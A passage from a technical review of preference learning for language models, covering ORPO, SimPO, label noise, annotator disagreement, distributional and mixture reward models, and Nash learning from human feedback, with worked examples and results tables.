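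With the pretraining stage, the reward model needed significantly fewer of the final comparisons to become accurate. This held even when the pretraining data was quite different from those comparisons. For example, pretraining on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, helped a model that later judged summaries. Pretraining on the task of telling human writing from model-generated writing also worked well, and that requires no preference labels.

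Simple pairs of better and worse texts made better pretraining data than full rankings. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* suggests that a model has trouble unlearning a detailed ranking during the short final stage, while simple pairs teach it useful features without giving it strong preferences. If so, biases from the pretraining data may also survive. A reward model that learned from website votes to score long, confident answers highly could keep doing so after pretraining, and then treat correct labels for short answers as likely errors.

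Developers can drop this stage if they have enough comparisons. It is most valuable when labels are few or noisy.

### What supervised fine-tuning supplies

Besides teaching a language model to answer, fine-tuning usually supplies DPO's reference model and the outputs that people compare.

The guarantee for robust DPO depends heavily on how much the fine-tuned model's outputs vary. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that they vary along every feature that the best answers might need. In their bound, $\kappa$ is the largest variance of the features under any model that training could produce, divided by the smallest variance under the fine-tuned model. The number of preference pairs needed grows in proportion to $\kappa$.

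For example, suppose the only feature is whether a reply cites a source. If a share $q$ of replies cite one, the variance is $q(1-q)$, which is at most 0.25. A starting model that cites a source in one reply out of a hundred has a variance of 0.0099, so $\kappa$ is about 25. Few of its pairs contain one reply with a source and one without, so learning whether people like sources takes about 25 times as many pairs as with a model that cites them half the time. A flip rate of 40% also multiplies the number of pairs needed by about 25, and the two factors multiply when both problems are present. If the starting model never cites a source, $\kappa$ is infinite and no number of labelled pairs is enough.

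The theorem requires good coverage, and fine-tuning is one way to get it. Outputs from other models or from people could also provide the missing comparisons, although the proof assumes that the fine-tuned model generated every output. But fine-tuning can reduce coverage if it teaches a model to answer every prompt in the same style.

Fine-tuning does little to teach the model which of two replies is better. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, trained a model with 350 million parameters on only the preferred replies in HH-RLHF. The probability of the rejected replies rose along with that of the preferred ones, and was sometimes higher. The loss rewards the model for imitating one reply but does not penalize the other, and both are written in the style of a helpful chatbot. This also suggests that flipped labels do limited harm during fine-tuning, at least when the two replies are similar,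 because imitating the wrong one still teaches the style they share.

### ORPO: one loss for both stages

ORPO, or odds ratio preference optimization, adds the missing penalty to the fine-tuning loss, so that a single stage does both jobs. Let $P_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of output $y$. Its odds are

$$\text{odds}_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{P_\theta(y\mid x)}{1-P_\theta(y\mid x)},$$

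and the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{ORPO}}=\mathbb E\Big[-\log P_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\lambda\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\Big].$$

The first term is supervised fine-tuning on the recorded winner. The second is the usual logistic preference loss, with log-odds as the score. Hong and colleagues set $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models, so the first term dominates. If both outputs have a mean token probability of 0.5 and $\lambda=0.1$, the loss pushes the winner's log-probability up with a weight of 1.1 and the loser's down with a weight of 0.1.

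That balance matters when labels are wrong. The noise corrections that need only $p$ would fit into the second term, but in this example they would leave 1.0 of the 1.1 untouched. The imitation term trains the model on the worse output of every flipped pair, and its weight doesn't fade when the model disagrees. A developer could correct this term as well. Applying the unbiased formula with a flip rate of 20% turns it into

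$$-1.33\,\log P_\theta(y_w\mid x)+0.33\,\log P_\theta(y_l\mid x),$$

which penalises the loser directly. Like the unbiased version of DPO, this has no lower limit, because the loser's log-probability can fall forever.

Hong and colleagues trained three models with ORPO on UltraFeedback alone. The table shows the models' win rates on two versions of the AlpacaEval benchmark. The first version compares each model with an older OpenAI model, and the second compares it with GPT-4.

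| Model | AlpacaEval 1 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, fine-tuning only | 48.4% | 0.1% |
| Phi-2, fine-tuning then DPO | 50.6% | 0.8% |
| Phi-2, ORPO | 71.8% | 6.4% |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B (reinforcement learning) | 81.1% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2 7B, ORPO | 81.3% | 9.4% |
| Zephyr-β (Mistral-7B, fine-tuning then DPO) | 90.6% | 11.0% |
| Mistral-7B, ORPO | 87.9% | 11.3% |
| Mistral-7B, ORPO on cleaned data | 91.4% | 12.2% |

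ORPO's large lead on Phi-2 is partly due to a weak baseline. The same two-stage recipe applied to Llama-2 7B produced outputs too poor to evaluate, even after fine-tuning alone, so the problem began before DPO. Zephyr-β is a fairer comparison because it started from the same Mistral model as ORPO and had separate fine-tuning on conversations from another data set. It beat ORPO by 2.7 points on the first version and tied with it on the second, where the standard errors are about 1 point. ORPO can therefore match a good two-stage recipe without the extra data.

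In the last row, ORPO was trained on the cleaned version of UltraFeedback, which is about the same size as the original. This raised the first score by 3.5 points, roughly twice the standard error of the difference. The gain in the second score was too small to distinguish from chance. The first result suggests that errors in the data hurt ORPO's performance, though it doesn't show whether they hurt it more than they would hurt DPO's.

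*RainbowPO* (2024), which compares the parts of many preference losses, groups ORPO with CPO because both combine a fine-tuning term with a preference term and use no reference model. In later tests by Cao and colleagues, CPO scored 2.2 and 4.9 points below DPO on the two models tested. However, those models had already been instruction-trained, so the fine-tuning term could improve them less than it would a model trained only to predict text.

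### Removing the reference model is a different step

ORPO removes the reference model and includes fine-tuning in its loss, but some methods do only the first. SimPO, for example, saves memory and computation by training without a reference model, but developers normally apply it to a fine-tuned model, so the separate fine-tuning stage usually remains.

Xu and colleagues included SimPO in their tests with label flips that depend on reply length. Each cell gives accuracy on clean UltraFeedback pairs, followed by the win rate against the fine-tuned model.

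| Model | DPO, 20% flips | SimPO, 20% flips | DPO, 40% flips | SimPO, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.9 / 62.9 | 66.6 / 62.8 | 65.0 / 56.1 | 57.1 / 39.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 71.4 / 45.8 | 67.0 / 54.8 | 62.1 / 35.4 | 63.8 / 45.0 |

With 40% of labels flipped, SimPO's win rate was 17 points below DPO's for Llama and almost 10 points above it for Mistral. Dropping the reference model evidently has no consistent effect on how much wrong labels hurt performance.

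Removing the reference model changes how a method that judges labels would start. In DPO, all labels begin with the same weight. Without a reference model, $p$ depends immediately on the probability the model assigns to each text. In ORPO, a winner with a mean token probability of 0.4 and a loser with one of 0.5 start at $p=0.4$, before any training on labels. A loss that discounts contradicted labels would then favour fluent, predictable replies from the first step. Kong and colleagues found that, in a model without preference training, this kind of signal can't separate correct labels from flipped ones. A developer who removes the reference model may therefore need a warm-up for the noise estimator more than one who keeps it.

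## Comparisons that conflict without anyone being wrong

Nearly all the methods described so far assume that each pair has one true preference, which a label either matches or reverses. This assumption fails when annotators want different things, and correcting the supposed errors can then make the model less accurate about what people want.

### Forty people who prefer full answers

Suppose 100 annotators compare brief and full replies to the same prompts. Sixty always choose the brief reply, forty always choose the full one, and nobody mislabels a comparison. A standard reward model learns that brief replies are preferred 60% of the time, which is correct for the group.

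RE-PO, which estimates each annotator's reliability from how well their labels match the model, reaches a different result. The table shows its calculation, assuming that every annotator starts with a reliability of 90% and that the model fits the labels as well as it can in each round.

| Round | Model's preference for brief replies | Reliability of the sixty | Reliability of the forty |
|---|---|---|---|
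| Start | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 62.5% | 94% | 84% |
| 2 | 71% | 97% | 69% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

By the third round, RE-PO counts the forty people as wrong every time, so it treats each of their votes for a full reply as a vote for a brief one. This solution fits every label perfectly, so more labels of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem.

Other comparisons can help. If half the pairs instead test accuracy, on which all 100 people agree, the same calculation settles on a 60% preference for brief replies and full reliability for everyone. But if reliability starts at 75%, it settles on a 100% preference for brief replies and 50% reliability for the forty. The model then gives no weight even to their correct judgments about accuracy.

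Leaving the labels uncorrected doesn't fully protect the forty people either. If the reference model writes brief and full replies equally often and $\beta=0.1$, the ideal DPO model for a 60% preference for brief replies writes them 98% of the time, because the log-odds equal the score gap of 0.41 divided by $\beta$.

### A cycle that no score can fit

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every annotator is consistent. If a third of annotators rank three outputs A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three.

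A Bradley-Terry model can't represent a circle of preferences, in which most labelers prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If each pair has the same number of labels, the best-fitting scores reproduce each output's total number of wins. Each output wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so all three get the same score and the model predicts an even split on every pair. Filtering out the minority's labels makes the problem worse, because the three remaining results are unanimous and still form a circle.

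Language models' choices also form cycles when researchers repeat the same comparisons many times. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains these cycles as a mixture of several consistent rankings. AI judges that label preference data could therefore produce cycles without choosing at random.

### What people disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* examined two data sets with several annotators per pair, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators disagreed about the winner on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, excluding pairs where every annotator had only a slight preference or none. The researchers sorted samples of these disagreements by cause and often found more than one cause per pair. The table lists the main causes.

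| Cause of disagreement (*Diverging Preferences*) | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, technical level or an unclear request. The last row covers flawed replies, but it isn't a rate of labelling mistakes, because some annotators may have overlooked the flaws while others noticed and forgave them.

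These figures depend on the researchers' guesses about why other people disagreed. The researchers agreed moderately with each other on the causes, with a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6. A careless click on a pair whose replies differ in length would also look like a disagreement about length. The study is good evidence that people often have reasonable grounds for disagreeing, but weaker evidence that carelessness is rare.

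Standard reward models can't identify these divided pairs. A Bradley-Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority votes did slightly worse than chance when a small score gap was used as the sign of division. AI judges can't identify them either. One picked a winner about as often on MultiPref's divided pairs (74%) as on the pairs where people agreed (73%). Win rates from such judges, which provide much of the evidence for noise-tolerant training, therefore can't show whether a method has erased a minority's preference.

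### How many raters it takes

With few raters, a divided pair looks much like a pair with one right answer and some mistaken votes. The table shows how often each kind of pair would produce a given number of votes for the losing side. It assumes independent votes and, for the pair with a right answer, a 16% error rate, inferred from how often InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other.

| Raters | Votes for the losing side | Opinion split 60–40 | One right answer, 16% errors |
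|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | at least 1 | 72% | 40% |
| 5 | at least 2 | 58% | 18% |
| 20 | at least 6 | 87% | 9% |

Simulations based on real ratings also favour larger panels. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, used ratings of toxicity, safety and offensiveness, among others, to find the fewest labels needed to tell a better model from a worse one. For every data set, about 1,000 labels were enough on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten raters per item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, explain that extra items help more if the goal is to match the majority, while extra raters help more if it is to capture the range of opinion.

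The number of raters needed rises when the simulation accounts for each person rating many items. In such a simulation on 350 chatbot conversations, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, needed 40 raters per conversation for majority-vote accuracy and 100 for some measures of the spread. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) recommends the opposite when the goal is to rank systems, because rating twice as many documents once each gave more stable results than rating each document twice. All these studies concern evaluation, so they are only a rough guide to training data, where a network can also learn from similar pairs.

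Collecting more votes on a pair shows whether raters disagree, but not why. If forty out of a hundred raters choose the full reply, they might like detail, or they might have missed an error in it.

### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the model, such as who the annotator was or which instructions they followed. They prove that with unlimited labels spread evenly over all pairs, a Bradley-Terry model ranks outputs by their Borda count,

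$$\text{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal A}P(a\succ b),$$

which is the average chance of output $a$ winning against the other outputs in the set $\mathcal A$. Borda count is an old voting rule, so a developer who pools labels is holding an election under that rule, knowingly or not.

The rule ignores how much each voter cares. In an example from the same paper, a college-advice chatbot learns whether to mention Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose mentioning the grants annoys 80% of users, a loss of one point each, and benefits the other 20% by 20 points each. The average gain is 3.2 points, but 80% of users vote against mentioning the grants, so the chatbot learns to leave them out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. They also note that under Borda count, annotators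 can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

Distributional preference learning doesn't solve this voting problem, but it can show where hidden context matters. It predicts a bell curve of scores for each output, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. If an annotator prefers $a$ to $b$, the loss is

$$-\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. A second version predicts a probability for each of several fixed score levels. The share of variation that the outputs themselves explain is

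$$r^2=\frac{\text{Var}(\mu)}{\text{Var}(\mu)+\mathbb E[s^2]}.$$

Anthropic's dialogue data provided a test, because annotators judged helpfulness in one part and harmlessness in the other. With the bell-curve version, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when the researchers combined the two without marking which comparisons came from which part.

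The spread can also guide decisions. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each reply by the 1st percentile of its predicted distribution, which for a bell curve is about $\mu-2.33s$. A safe reply with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.2 gets 0.53, while a harmful but helpful one with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1.0 gets −0.83. They tested this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model preferred the harmful reply in 25.1% of cases. The version with fixed score levels did so in 32.1% of cases when judged by its means and 13.4% when judged by the 1st percentile, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

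This approach keeps contradictory labels as evidence that people disagree, but it doesn't separate differences of opinion from mistakes, because random slips also widen the predicted spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues count irrational choices as one kind of hidden context. A single pair determines only the ratio inside $\Phi$, so estimating the spread requires comparisons with other outputs. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains similar models on the share of votes for each output, which requires several labels per pair.

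### Several reward models in one

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, published in May 2026, train several reward networks, called experts, on comparisons of simulated robot clips. A gating network looks at a clip $c$ and gives each expert $k$ a weight $g_k(c)$, with the weights adding up to 1. The clip's score is

$$R(c)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}g_k(c)\,R_k(c),$$

and training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to these scores. An extra term, $\lambda\sum_k(\bar g_k-1/K)^2$, keeps the average weights $\bar g_k$ nearly equal so that one expert doesn't take over.

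The labels came from 100 people for the movement and maze tasks and 10 for the robot-arm tasks. The table gives success rates for the robot-arm tasks and average scores for the others.

| Reward model (Yuan and colleagues) | Movement | Mazes | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores single steps | 60.7 | 25.6 | 62.7% |
| RIME's filter, adapted to fixed data | 67.3 | 30.8 | 62.5% |
| One expert that reads whole clips | 77.4 | 48.6 | 73.4% |
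| PrefMoE, four experts | 84.3 | 55.0 | 74.6% |

Four experts beat one by about 7 points on the movement tasks. With the same number of pairs, the advantage was negligible with 10 annotators and substantial with 100. PrefMoE lost 3.4 points for each additional 10% of labels flipped, half as much as the single expert did.

Yuan and colleagues argue that the experts capture different criteria that annotators use. The formula allows this only to a limited extent, because the gate takes the clip as input but not the annotator's identity. PrefMoE therefore makes the same prediction for two people who disagree about a pair. It also gives each clip a single score, so it can't represent a cycle. It can apply different standards to different kinds of clip, which may explain the gains, but so might the extra parameters of four experts.

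A mixture of preference probabilities is more flexible. If a share $\pi_k$ of people follow reward model $r_k$, then

$$P(a\succ b)=\sum_k\pi_k\,\sigma\big(r_k(a)-r_k(b)\big).$$

A mixture of three equal groups that rank the outputs A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B reproduces the cycle when the score gaps within each ranking are large: about two in three choices favor A over B, B over C, and C over A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* uses this kind of mixture to recover separate rankings from a model's combined choices. A mixture could also keep the preferences of both the annotators who want brief replies and those who want full ones, but the developer would still have to decide which reward model to use for each user.

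### Nash learning and general preference models

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, dispense with the single score. Their preference model takes two outputs together and predicts the probability $\mathcal P(y\succ y')$ that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $y'$. Training then looks for a language model $\pi$ that no rival $\pi'$ beats more than half the time:

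$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}\mathcal P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

This is a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that an opponent can't exploit. In the cycle, it means producing A, B and C each a third of the time, as in rock, paper, scissors.

Munos and colleagues show that the equilibrium is less sensitive than a reward model to small changes in the population. In their example, one group prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and the third prefers C to A, and each is indifferent about the other pairs. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of people, the equilibrium is 35% A, 35% B and 30% C. A language model that simply maximised the Bradley-Terry score would always produce B, but switch to always producing A if the first group grew to slightly more than a third.

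The Nash-MD algorithm repeats two steps. Here $\mu$ is the reference model, $\eta$ is the step size and $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

1. Blend the current model with the reference model: $\pi_t^\mu(y)\propto\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\mu(y)^{\eta\tau}$.
2. Raise the probability of outputs that beat the blend: $\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_t^\mu(y)\,e^{\eta\,\mathcal P(y\succ\pi_t^\mu)}$.

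Suppose the blend produces A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. C then beats the blend 54% of the time, A beats it 50% of the time and B 46%. The update therefore favours C, which beats the overused A. Munos and colleagues prove that if the model is a simple table of output probabilities and the step size shrinks suitably, the distance from the penalised equilibrium after $T$ rounds is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) extends convergence guarantees to models with adjustable parameters.

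On text summaries judged by a large language model, the best Nash-MD version beat a standard reward-model version 59.8% of the time. Munos and colleagues caution against treating this as a fair comparison because the two methods relied on different trained models. The test also doesn't show that preference cycles caused the gain.

Nash learning doesn't protect a minority preference when there are only two options. If 60% of people prefer brief replies to full ones, a policy that always writes brief replies wins 60% of comparisons against one that always writes full replies. Without a penalty, the equilibrium therefore never produces a full reply.

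Comparing every pair of outputs is slow when there are many candidates. *General preference models* give each output a list of numbers $v$ instead of one score, and calculate

$$s(a,b)=v_a^\top W v_b,\qquad W^\top=-W,\qquad P(a\succ b)=\sigma\big(s(a,b)\big).$$

The condition on $W$ ensures that $s(a,b)=-s(b,a)$. With two numbers per output, the outputs can be points on a circle, and $s(a,b)$ can be a multiple of the sine of the angle from $a$ to $b$. Spacing A, B and C evenly around the circle, with a multiplier of 0.8, gives the two-in-three cycle.

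*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tested a general preference model on four data sets built to contain cycles, such as honesty beating truthfulness, truthfulness beating helpfulness and helpfulness beating honesty. It predicted every comparison correctly, while Bradley-Terry models scored between 50% and 63%. A Bradley-Terry model can score at most 67% on such data, because any ranking of three outputs contradicts at least one of the three comparisons in a cycle. The experiment shows that the general model can represent cycles, but it gives no evidence about how often people's preferences form them.

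The circle has a drawback. An output D that everyone preferred to A, B and C would need all three to lie within the half-circle after it, which is impossible when they are evenly spaced. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that adding more numbers per output helps, but that for any fixed amount some cycle leaves no room for an overall winner. They therefore add an ordinary score gap:

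$$s(a,b)=r(a)-r(b)+v_a^\top Wv_b.$$

A high enough $r(D)$ then puts D above the whole cycle. With a small language model, the combined model improved accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by about 1.2 points, a modest practical gain from modelling cycles.

### Ties as a third label

Labels can split evenly between outputs A and B when everyone finds them equally good, or when half of people strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B. Recording a tie as half a vote for each output, as Yuan and colleagues do, makes the two cases indistinguishable. Keeping ties as a separate label can distinguish them.

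*Diverging Preferences* models the gap between two outputs' scores as a bell curve and divides the possible gaps into ranges. A gap between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference. If the average gap is zero and the standard deviation is 0.3, the model predicts about 90% ties. With a standard deviation of 3, it predicts 13% ties and 62% strong preferences, half in each direction. During training, the method also accounts for the tendency of one person's scores for two similar outputs to rise and fall together.

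On MultiPref, this version predicted 66% of annotators' preferences correctly, the same as a Bradley-Terry model. It also ranked a strongly divided pair above an agreed one 61.5% of the time. The 2023 loss, which ignores ties, did so 54.9% of the time and predicted only 53% of preferences correctly. A rate of 61.5% is still too low for a developer to rely on the model instead of asking several people.

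### Whether disagreement is noise

In *Robust Preference Optimization*, the first version of the RE-PO paper, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) accept that people legitimately disagree. But they argue that such disagreement is "functionally equivalent to noise" for an algorithm learning one shared preference, and they try to learn a hidden collective preference. Pan and colleagues similarly treat the greater disagreement on ambiguous prompts as content-dependent noise. One practical reason for this approach is that a developer who releases one assistant has to choose a default reply length, and none will suit everyone. Another is that most data sets have too few labels per person to model each annotator's taste.

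Others do not equate disagreement with noise. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" only for variation that hides a true label, and calls disagreement a signal when the task depends on people's beliefs and experience. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that combining the labels is a choice about whose preferences count, even if the developer never makes that choice openly.

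The critics are right that slips and minority preferences aren't equivalent. Correcting for slips recovers what people wanted, but applying the same correction to a minority's preferences invents a consensus. The supposed collective preference also depends on who is recruited, since hiring sixty people who like full replies and forty who like brief ones would reverse it. Cao and colleagues' argument holds only after someone has decided who belongs in the group and that one preference should represent everyone in it.

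Keeping every disagreement has drawbacks too, because careless answers and shared biases would count as points of view. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. For some requests, a developer can avoid choosing a side by training the model to ask what the user wants. However, scoring by AI judges discourages this. In *Diverging Preferences*, an AI judge gave clarifying questions an average of 6.9 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for replies that covered several readings of the request.

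### Data that could separate the cases

Knowing who gave each label helps distinguish errors from differences in preference. Suppose each person labels two pairs, each containing a short reply and a full one, and 40% of all labels favour the full reply. If those labels are independent errors that anyone might make, many people will choose the full reply in one pair and the short reply in the other, whereas almost nobody will if the labels come from a group that prefers full replies.

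| The same person's two choices | Independent errors | Two camps, no slips |
|---|---|---|
| Brief both times | 36% | 60% |
| Full both times | 16% | 40% |
| One of each | 48% | 0% |

If annotators fall into two camps on a question, each can judge two different pairs that raise it. Even if everyone slipped 10% of the time, only 18% would side with a different camp on each pair. A few dozen annotators would usually be enough to distinguish this disagreement from random choices. This works only if the developer knows which pairs raise the same question. Otherwise, the developer could ask people to repeat a comparison after some time to see which choices are stable.

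Stated reasons can help distinguish a stable opinion from a stable bias. If an annotator rejects a reply because it names the wrong capital, someone can check the claim, but a complaint that the reply is too long can be checked only if the prompt asked for a certain length.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses quality grades as another check. It discards a pair as an error if the chosen reply has a lower grade than the rejected one, and treats other differences in grading as real disagreement. This rule is too strict if people grade replies by different standards when they see them separately, as earlier experiments suggest.

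Few data sets contain all this information. Pandita, Welty and colleagues note that evaluations typically collect three to five ratings per item and lack identifiers that track each rater across items. Sometimes the information exists but is not published. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 were first released with only combined labels, and the study of diverging preferences became possible when their creators shared the individual answers.
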